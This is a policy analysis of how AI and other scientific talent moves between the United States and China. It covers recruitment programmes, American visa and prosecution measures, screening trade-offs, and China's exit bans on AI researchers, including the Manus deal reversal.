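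*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the moves of AI staff among about 16,000 American firms. Firms gained more in productivity and innovation when they hired from flat, lean organisations, which have few layers of management, possibly because people there see more of the work. But firms that can attract these people may have been improving anyway, and most of the 16,000 were far from the frontier of AI.

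The lag between Chinese and American models is the closest thing to a direct measure of how far knowledge has spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers unreleased American models, so the real gap is probably larger.

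Chinese companies have had less access to advanced chips, which should widen the gap between their models and American ones. Something must be offsetting this, but not necessarily recruits from American companies. Chinese companies have thousands of good researchers and can read published work. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Buck thinks open-weight developers have probably done a good deal of this, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than their methods are. If he is right, the models could be three months behind while the researchers' knowledge is much further behind.

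Distillation might also help explain the larger gap in cybersecurity, because closed models often refuse to help with hacking, which leaves a rival less to copy. This is only a guess, and the two estimates use different tests.

The history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is some evidence that job moves matter less than they seem to. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 but released its first one, o1, only in September 2024. Staff moved between companies throughout those ten months, yet no rival released a comparable model first. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the others already knew the method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1, without any publicly known recruit from OpenAI. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used distillation, but o1 hid its full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply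 have copied it. Knowing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek more than any individual could have.

Access to American staff and chips also does not guarantee a short lag. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi. The comparison is a little unfair because American companies usually keep their strongest models closed, but Amazon can recruit from other American AI companies far more easily than Moonshot can.

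This evidence suggests that a senior recruit can save a company some months on a particular method, but that such recruits probably do not account for most of China's progress. Recruits may matter more to companies that start late. They may also matter more if the leading companies begin to keep their best models to themselves, because rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to. Buck expects the insiders' advantage to grow if AI starts to speed up AI research.

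### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Like bomb designers, AI researchers rely on judgement where theory can't guide them, and they learn much of that judgement from colleagues. Recipients in both fields also need experience, so a training recipe, like the documents Stemmler took to Iraq, is most useful to a team that has already tried to do the work itself.

However, AI researchers can learn much faster. A bomb designer needed perhaps ten years to train fully, while Yao Shunyu became Tencent's chief AI scientist within about two years of finishing his doctorate. Yao is exceptional, but other AI researchers can also learn quickly because they can run a small experiment in days, whereas nuclear tests were rare and expensive. Quick experiments also let rivals rediscover a secret sooner, so a recruit's knowledge goes out of date faster.

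An AI company sells access to its model, and someone else can use the answers to train another model, which is called distillation. Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent. The nearest thing was collecting fallout from a rival's test, which gave some clues to the bomb's design but did not help anyone produce uranium or plutonium.

Model weights are an even bigger difference between nuclear and AI research. A thief who stole a complete bomb design would still need fissile material and a factory, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and could run it with enough chips, without knowing how it was trained. A country worried about this kind of transfer should therefore care at least as much about who can access the weights as about where its researchers go next.

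## Whom countries recruit and whom they keep out

A government can decide which foreigners may work in its country and can pay people to come, but it cannot easily stop researchers from moving between companies inside its borders. China has spent heavily to persuade its scientists abroad to return. The United States long attracted foreign scientists with little effort, but since 2018 it has added restrictions on them, such as visa bans and bars on sensitive work. Other countries have started to recruit the people these restrictions deter.

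### China's Thousand Talents programmes

China launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to recruit leading scientists from abroad. It typically offered a bonus of about one million yuan (roughly $150,000), research funding and help with housing. Some recruits moved full time, while others kept their foreign jobs and worked in China for part of the year. The part-time contracts caused much of the trouble with the United States because some recipients hid them from their American employers and funders. Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with a university in Wuhan worth up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to the government about it and of tax offences. In 2025 he took a full-time post in Shenzhen.

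In 2010 China added the Young Thousand Talents scheme, which required a full-time move to China. According to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), the scheme offered funding and benefits to more than 3,500 researchers between 2011 and 2017, most of them under 40. Foreigners could apply, but it mainly brought back people born in China who had taken graduate degrees abroad.

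The best evidence on the young scientists' scheme comes from *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023), which compared recruits with similar scientists who had stayed in universities abroad. After returning, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than those who stayed, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. They also published 144 percent more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. So the scheme seems to have turned junior researchers into team leaders.

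Most of this gain probably came from money. When Shi and colleagues accounted for the returnees' larger budgets and teams, the difference in output shrank considerably. An American university might have got a similar result by giving the same people the same laboratories. They also could not determine how many recruits would have gone home without the offer, and the number of papers is weak evidence of military use.

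China's return incentive scheme was less successful at attracting the very best scientists. Its recruits were good before they returned, but below the top category. Leading researchers preferred the West because they expected less "administrative intervention" there, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

China stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan after American investigators began to pursue its members in 2018, but it kept recruiting. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor programme called Qiming, which focused on fields such as computer chips, was offering bonuses of three to five million yuan.

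### Former Los Alamos scientists in China

*The Los Alamos Club*, published in 2022 by Strider Technologies, an American company that sells intelligence about security risks, used public records to identify at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese talent programmes. At least one had held a top-secret clearance. Strider linked the group to Chinese work on hypersonic missiles, quieter submarines, drones and warheads that penetrate deep underground. Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, contributed to hypersonics research and became president of a university in Shenzhen that hired other Los Alamos alumni.

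The 162 moves average fewer than five a year, and 147 were by visitors, postdocs or other temporary staff, who mostly do unclassified research. Like the studies of DeepSeek's staff, the report leaves out those who stayed in America, so it cannot be used to calculate a return rate. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb twenty years before the first of these moves.

Still, the report is among the best evidence that ordinary scientific careers can benefit a rival's military. Fluid dynamics is open science, and hypersonic missile designers need to know it. Most of the moves appear to have been legal, so prosecutors could have done little about them. The United States could have refused to admit these people or tried harder to keep them.

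### Offers from China, Europe, Britain and Canada

China's K visa for young foreigners in science and technology took effect on 1 October 2025. Unlike most Chinese work visas, it does not require an employer or an invitation. The visa makes it much easier to enter China to start a company or join a research institute, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy. China is also building centres for foreign talent in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Young Chinese people who were already struggling to find work complained about the visa. It removes some paperwork, but foreigners still face the language barrier and censorship, and China's earlier programmes attracted few people without Chinese roots.

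Western governments began similar campaigns in 2025, after the Trump administration cut research grants and threatened universities.

| Place | Scheme | Money | Expected recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Choose Europe | €500 million for 2025–27 | No fixed number |
| France | Safe Place for Science, at Aix-Marseille University | €15 million | About 20 |
| Britain | Global Talent Fund | £54 million over five years | 60–80, with their teams |
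| Canada | Recruitment measures in the 2025 budget | C$1.7 billion | More than 1,000 |

The British fund works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per recruit, including the cost of a research team. That is attractive to a biologist who has lost a grant, but an AI company may pay a single researcher more in a year. The schemes are more likely to attract university scientists and new graduates than senior staff at frontier AI companies.

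In March 2025 the journal Nature asked its readers whether they were considering leaving the United States because of the Trump administration's disruption of science. Of the more than 1,600 people who answered, 75 percent said they were. Articles about an American brain drain often cite this figure, but the respondents were volunteers, and people who were angry or afraid had more reason to reply. As with the survey of Russian scientists, those who said they were considering leaving might not leave.

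Counts of what scientists have actually done are much lower. On Nature's job site, American scientists sent 32 percent more applications for foreign jobs in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Aix-Marseille received nearly 300 applications, and its first eight researchers arrived that June. CNN counted at least 85 scientists who had left American institutions for full-time jobs in China between the start of 2024 and September 2025, more than half of them in 2025. CNN must have missed less prominent people, but even several times as many would be a tiny fraction of American scientists. In AI, most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed also stayed. A larger exodus could still come, since academic moves often take a year or more to arrange.

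### American entry restrictions and their status

Several American measures now limit which foreign scientists can enter the country or what they can work on. The China Initiative, a prosecution campaign, affected many of the same people.

| Measure | Main people affected | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed export rule | Foreign citizens who need access to controlled technology | In force for decades |
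| China Initiative, 2018 | Scientists of Chinese descent | Ended in February 2022 |
| Proclamation 10043, 2020 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military links | In force, with no end date |
| Bar at nuclear weapons laboratories, 2025 | Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | In force, with waivers |
| $100,000 H-1B fee, 2025 | New skilled workers from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but blocked in court |
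| Limits on student stays, 2026 | Most foreign students and exchange visitors | Rule issued in July |

The US deemed export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company that would need a licence to send a manufacturing process to Shanghai also needs one before it can show the plans to a Chinese engineer in Texas. The rule exempts permanent residents, published work, and basic research that scientists intend to publish. It matters a good deal in chip manufacturing but less in AI, because most AI training methods are not on the control list.

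Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research in the United States if they have worked for, studied at or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. It does not apply to undergraduates. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the about 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. President Biden left it in place.

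The government has changed direction several times on other Chinese students. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would "aggressively revoke visas" held by Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values*, the civil rights group Asian Law Caucus objected that this targeted people for their nationality rather than their conduct, and that the government had not explained its grounds. By August Trump was saying that America would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number it had. A Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), urged him to reverse that decision because universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities".

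The July 2026 rule limits most students and exchange visitors to four years, according to The News International's *Trump tightens visa rules for students, exchange visitors and foreign journalists* (2026). Previously, they could generally stay for as long as their studies lasted. An American doctorate in science usually takes five or six years, so most doctoral students will have to apply for an extension partway through their research. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports growing concern among Chinese students, both those already in the United States and those planning to come.

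In August the Trump administration also restricted internships for international students. UCLA and UC Berkeley paused some work permit applications, according to CNA's *Trump administration restricts internships for international students* (2026). AI doctoral students often get their first experience with large models and their first job offers through such internships.

US student visas have already fallen sharply. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, counted 40,034 visas for Chinese students in its figures for the 2025–26 school year, down 34 percent from 2024. Visas for Indians fell by 62 percent, to 22,149, according to LaChance (2026), in *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*. These totals include undergraduates and doctoral students in every subject, so the change in AI could be quite different. Although the security argument for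 restriction is mostly about China, India lost a much larger share of its visas.

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new worker they brought from abroad, compared with earlier fees of $2,000 to $5,000. Exceptions were to be "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He found that the government had exceeded its authority and had not followed the law on making regulations, AP's *Federal Judge Strikes Down $100,000 Fee On New H-1B Visas* (2026) reports.

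The Trump administration is still pursuing the $100,000 H-1B visa fee after a court struck it down. In July, an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the normal regulatory process (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*). In September, Trump extended the original order for a year, even though the government could not enforce it.

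The fee probably had little effect on the leading AI companies while it was in force. Employers paid it for just over 700 petitions in the first year, according to Jacob (2026), in *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*. The government had exempted most people already in the country, including foreign graduates of American universities starting their first jobs. A company that pays a researcher several million dollars a year can afford another $100,000, but a university laboratory or a small start-up often can't. The largest reported effect was on big outsourcing firms, whose H-1B registrations fell by 92 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Few of these firms' workers do frontier research.

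The rules at the national laboratories target weapons more directly. In fiscal year 2023 the laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. Since April 2025 the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) may not admit citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea beyond their public areas without a waiver. Laboratories that do mainly open science, such as Argonne, can still admit them after a review. A similar rule during the Second World War could have kept out Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor.

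### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of technology. It never defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so outsiders had to compile their own lists. MIT Technology Review, cited by Simon, counted at least 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88 percent of them of Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. By 2021 about a third of the cases had ended in a conviction or guilty plea.

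Many of the cases against academics concerned failures to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, and these were less successful than the cases against spies. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to agree. But in November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting its engineers to give talks in China.

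The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" in February 2022, saying that the campaign had created a harmful perception of bias, but it continued to prosecute espionage. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring back a similar programme, but it did not become law. Congress had already taken a simpler approach to undisclosed contracts in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which denies federal research money to members of foreign talent programmes that it classes as malign.

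### What the restrictions have changed

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and co-authors, 2023) used the addresses on research papers to count scientists with Chinese names who left American institutions. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from about half to two-thirds. Departures rose by about 75 percent after the China Initiative began.

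The China Initiative did not cause all of this increase. A 75 percent rise to 2,621 implies that about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, so departures had already been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The remaining 800 or so are a rough upper limit on the initiative's effect, because the pandemic also disrupted lives and careers, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs every year.

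Xie and co-authors also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin professors in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped circulate the survey, so frightened professors may have been more likely to answer. But if even half as many gave up federal grants, the United States lost research from professors who stayed in the country, and counts of departures do not include that loss.

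Song-Chun Zhu is the best-known AI researcher to have left the United States in this period. He spent 28 years there, became a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and received large grants from American defence agencies for his work on computer vision. In 2020 he moved to Beijing to lead a new state-backed institute for general AI. Critics of the China Initiative cite him as a scientist it drove away. Critics of openness point out that he had set up a research institute in his home province while American taxpayers were funding his work in Los Angeles. In 2025 Zhu told The Guardian that China had offered him resources he could never have had in America, which suggests that the offer mattered at least as much as fear of the Initiative. He is sceptical of large language models, so his return may have done little for the Chinese models that now compete with American ones.

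Changes in student behaviour probably matter more than a few famous departures. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used researchers' CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not fall.

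Some evidence suggests that the China Initiative also hurt Chinese research. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) compared Chinese scientists who had previously worked with Americans with those who had worked with other foreigners. After the initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers, measured by citations, fell. Losing access to American colleagues can therefore slow a rival, at least for a time, though the study did not measure progress on weapons or AI models.

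Companies that cannot bring foreign workers in often hire them abroad instead. The economist Britta Glennon studied the years around 2004, when the annual limit on new H-1B visas dropped from 195,000 to 65,000. American multinationals that relied on the visa expanded their foreign offices more than others did, especially in Canada, India and China. For every visa worker they could not get, they hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international firms hired 0.9. This complicates the security case for restricting visas, because American officials have a much harder time watching an engineer in a company's Beijing office than one in Seattle. Leading AI companies may be more reluctant than the firms of 2004 to put their most sensitive work in China, but several already do research in London and Zurich.

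Long waits for permanent residence can drive people away even when nobody intends to exclude them. American law limits people born in any one country to about 7 percent of the permanent residence places available each year in the main categories, so applicants from China and India wait far longer than others. Kahn and MacGarvie (2020), in *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs*, found that each year of delay lowered the share of Chinese graduates who stayed by 2.4 percentage points. For Indian graduates, a delay of at least five and a half years lowered it by 8.9 points. By this estimate, a four-year delay would make the United States lose nearly ten of every 100 Chinese graduates it had trained, without improving its security.

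### The case for restriction

China recruits American-trained scientists, and its policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian research available to its armed forces. *Brain Scanning* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2025), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that scientists who move to China are a "force multiplier" for its military technology and warns that such moves let China get around export controls. An engineer who returns to China brings knowledge of how to design chips, even if the United States blocks shipments of the chips themselves.

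Supporters of restriction can add that if 999 foreign researchers are honest and one copies a frontier model's weights, the one may matter more than the rest. Fuchs alone did enough damage to justify considerable caution about everyone else at Los Alamos. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens to support intelligence work, and its security services can put pressure on relatives at home. A researcher who arrives with no intention of spying may therefore have little choice later.

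A scientist can help a rival country without breaking the law, as the Los Alamos alumni show. Prosecuting theft does not stop someone from going home with ten years of experience. On this view, a government that does not want China to have that experience has to act before the scientist acquires it.

DiEuliis and Giordano recommend less drastic measures: better-funded careers for scientists in defence research, stricter background checks, and a task force to monitor which scientists leave and what they work on. They think departures can be useful intelligence, because a rival that suddenly hires many experts in one field is probably short of them. Peierls looked for similar clues in German physics journals during the war. Their essay has no data on how much China gains from returning scientists, and its concern about people leaving the United States supports keeping researchers at least as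 much as it supports refusing to admit them.

### The case for openness

Simon argues that the United States has gained more than China has from training Chinese students. He cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. He puts the rate for earlier graduates at 85 to 95 percent after five years, although a chart in his brief shows somewhat lower rates. More than 750,000 graduates of Chinese origin work in the United States, mostly in technical jobs. In 2023, Chinese citizens also made up nearly a quarter of foreign science and engineering graduates on the extended work permits that follow an American degree.

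The effect of refusing foreign students depends heavily on the stay rate. Suppose the United States admits 1,000 Chinese doctoral students, of whom 830 stay and 170 return to China. If it had refused all 1,000 and they had remained in China, China would have 1,000 researchers instead of 170. The ban would leave China worse off only if each American-trained returnee contributed more than about six people trained at home (1,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 5.9), or about three if half of those refused had settled in Britain or Canada. In either case the United States would lose 830 researchers.

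This calculation works much better for ordinary science than for secret work. A returnee who knows how to build a particular weapon, or how a leading company trains its models, could easily be worth more than six people who don't. It also assumes that the 830 who stay do no harm. But most AI students never learn any secrets, and China now trains so many good researchers that an American doctorate is unlikely to make anyone six times as useful.

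Simon's other arguments are harder to test. He thinks that exclusion gives China a stronger reason to build up its own universities, and that American scientists who work with Chinese colleagues can see what China is doing. Both arguments are plausible, but China was investing heavily in its universities long before 2018, and collaboration also lets Chinese scientists see what Americans are doing. In 2025 a House committee identified about 1,400 recent papers from Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners, more than half of which involved organisations linked to China's defence industry.

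The benefits of admitting foreign students also take years to arrive. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not join a company until 2031 or 2032, while someone already working on a frontier model could leave with its secrets at any time. A government that cares mostly about the next two or three years might therefore accept losing students, but it would have less reason to drive out experienced researchers, whose work it would lose immediately.

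### Screening individuals

Simon proposes "smart openness", which would leave education and basic research open and put stricter controls on a short, clearly defined list of sensitive fields. Officials could consider nationality but could not refuse someone on that basis alone. They would look mainly at the project, the technology and the applicant's undisclosed ties. DiEuliis and Giordano also want better vetting, so people who disagree about how dangerous China is can still agree on much of the proposal.

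Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, introduced in 2007, requires many foreign students and researchers to get clearance before they work on subjects with military uses. Citizens of close allies are exempt. Refusals rose from 128 in 2020 to 1,104 in 2022, after the government extended the scheme to researchers in 2021. Officials do not normally give reasons, so applicants and universities cannot tell how many refusals were mistakes.

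Some screening mistakes are unavoidable because spies are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants would pass on secrets, and screening catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would stop 16 spies, miss four, and turn away 499 honest people, so only about 3 percent of those refused would be spies. These rates are invented, but the real ones are unlikely to be much better, because officials have to use a CV and a few forms to predict what people will do years later.

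Officials therefore rely on cruder signs. Proclamation 10043 treats attendance at certain universities as a sign of military links, even though a Chinese student may have chosen one as a teenager for its ranking or because it was close to home. The government has not published a full list of the institutions it covers, so students can't always find out in advance whether they are eligible. Simon warns that universities without trained security staff also become too cautious and refuse harmless work.

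Vetting can also miss the most dangerous spies. British security officers cleared Fuchs repeatedly, despite reports that he had been a communist in Germany. Nationality would not have been a better guide, since the Los Alamos spy Ted Hall was an American from New York and Nunn May was British by birth.

Controlling access to a secret is often safer than trying to predict who will steal it. An AI company can limit the number of people who can copy its model weights, log every large transfer and require two people to approve it. These controls work the same way on a Chinese student, an American citizen and an employee who becomes a spy ten years after being hired. They do much less to protect a training method that a researcher can remember, so governments still have to decide whom to trust with that knowledge. Wrongly turning someone away is also a risk, because that person may go to work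 for the rival the government was worried about, as Qian Xuesen did.

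## Stopping scientists from leaving

Exit restrictions are limits that a country or employer places on scientists leaving it, such as travel bans or bars on working for a rival. A government that imposes them already knows what its scientists work on, whereas visa officials have to guess what a stranger will do years later. China now applies exit restrictions to some of its leading AI researchers, and reportedly to some of their families.

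### Lists, approvals and passports

Chinese organisations often run their own approval systems for travel abroad. The employer, or the authority above it, lists the people whose work it considers sensitive, keeps their passports and returns them for approved trips. According to Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, someone who travels without this approval has generally broken an internal rule and faces discipline at work. A formal exit ban, by contrast, comes from a government authority, which notifies the immigration service. Immigration officers then stop the person at the border, even if the employer has approved the trip.

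An engineer whose employer has locked up their passport may have no legal way to leave China. The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) sets a fine of 1,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $700) for crossing the border illegally, or five to ten days' detention in serious cases. China's state secrets law also requires people in classified posts to get approval before going abroad, and it restricts their travel and new jobs for a period after they leave the post.

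### From nuclear scientists to DeepSeek

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). The first reports about private AI companies came in March 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States. The officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information or that American companies might acquire valuable technology, according to The Decoder.

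According to NDTV, the technology news site The Information reported later that month that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key staff, especially in research and development. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time. Nobody confirmed how many had handed over their passports, or whether the government or the company's managers had given the order.

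By May 2026, Chinese government agencies were requiring top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Employers collected passports on the grounds that the staff might know state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the line between company policy and government guidance as blurred.

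In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. Officials planned to restrict more people over time, according to *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026).

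A rule that keeps families at home makes the other controls much more effective. An engineer who goes to a conference in Singapore is less likely to stay there if their spouse and children are still in Hangzhou.

These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the many articles that repeat them add no independent confirmation. But three news organisations reported them over eighteen months and their reports are consistent, so the main claim is probably right. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the lists.

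### What the 2026 regulation allows

The published law is narrower than the reported practice. China's exit and entry regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Its stated aims include protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns tourists, foreigners and visa agents, but Article 4 adds grounds for stopping Chinese citizens from leaving. The table is based on the text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

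| Ground for a ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for illegal border crossing or for obtaining travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years after return |
| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | None stated |

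The last ground matters most for AI. It applies only to someone who has broken a rule, and Song and Guan conclude that a person's occupation or employer is not enough to invoke it. Under Article 6, the authority must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and of the ways to challenge it.

These safeguards are weaker than they look. The authority may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security, an exception that could cover almost any frontier AI case. It does not have to show that the violation did any harm, and it can leave the ban in place indefinitely. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation, interprets Article 4 as an explicit legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk (*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, 2026). However, the 2012 law already let the government stop people from leaving on that ground, so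 the regulation mostly spells out an existing power.

Article 4 does not require AI researchers in general to seek approval, and it does not mention employers holding passports or restrictions on families. Song and Guan find no new approval system in the regulation. The practices Bloomberg described must therefore rest on something else, such as the state secrets law, internal rules or informal pressure.

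A regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, also restricts companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

Companies may add their own restrictions out of caution. Song and Guan advise them to check trips by core technical staff in advance and to consider whether even a conversation abroad could count as exporting controlled technology. A company lawyer who is unsure will probably tell the engineer not to travel.

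### How China undid the sale of Manus

The best-documented case of exit restrictions on AI founders involves Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own. According to Chambers, engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version. Manus released its agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. On 29 December, with 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, it announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

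Chinese officials said Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026). On 8 January the commerce ministry said it would assess whether Manus's sale to Meta complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this from three unnamed sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The foreign ministry said it had no information about a ban (Caixin, *China Says It Has No Information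 on Reported Exit Ban*, 2026).

On 27 April the commission ordered Meta and Manus to undo the sale. This was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its rules for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no company, which suggests that officials were focused on the people and technology that came from China rather than on the Singapore company.

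In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that in August Manus announced it would become independent and delete some of the user data created since the sale.

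Several former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion. Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent acquired Benchmark's old stake and became the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). By September the founding team was running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). There seems to be no public report on whether Xiao and Ji are now allowed to leave China.

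The travel ban probably strengthened the government's position, because two of the founders were in China while Meta and most of Manus's staff were outside it. Officials could stop the two from leaving only because they had come when summoned. Other founders may now move abroad earlier and avoid visiting China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on China's technology founders, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. The order also came too late to recover whatever Meta had learned in four months of working with Manus.

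### Limits on working for a rival elsewhere

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have focused on particular jobs and technologies, mostly in chipmaking. In 2022 Taiwan began requiring some people who work on "national core key technologies" to get approval before travelling to mainland China. The rule covers people whose work receives government funding above a set level, and it still applies for three years after they leave that work. Those who travel without approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). Another law passed that year set a prison sentence of up to 12 years for giving such technology to China.

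Taiwan's courts had already tried to stop one engineer from helping a rival. Liang Mong-song left the chipmaker TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung, its South Korean competitor. In 2015 Taiwan's highest court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and led its work on more advanced chips. The ruling covered only one employer for a limited time, but Liang's technical judgement was still valuable long afterwards.

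In South Korea, a law that took effect in 2022 lets companies with strategic technologies designate key specialists and sign contracts that restrict their moves to foreign competitors. If a specialist consents, the company can ask the government for their travel records. Korean courts also enforce ordinary non-compete agreements. In 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK Hynix engineer to stop working for the American company Micron or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. The engineer had left SK Hynix in July 2022 under a two-year agreement, which had only about five months left.

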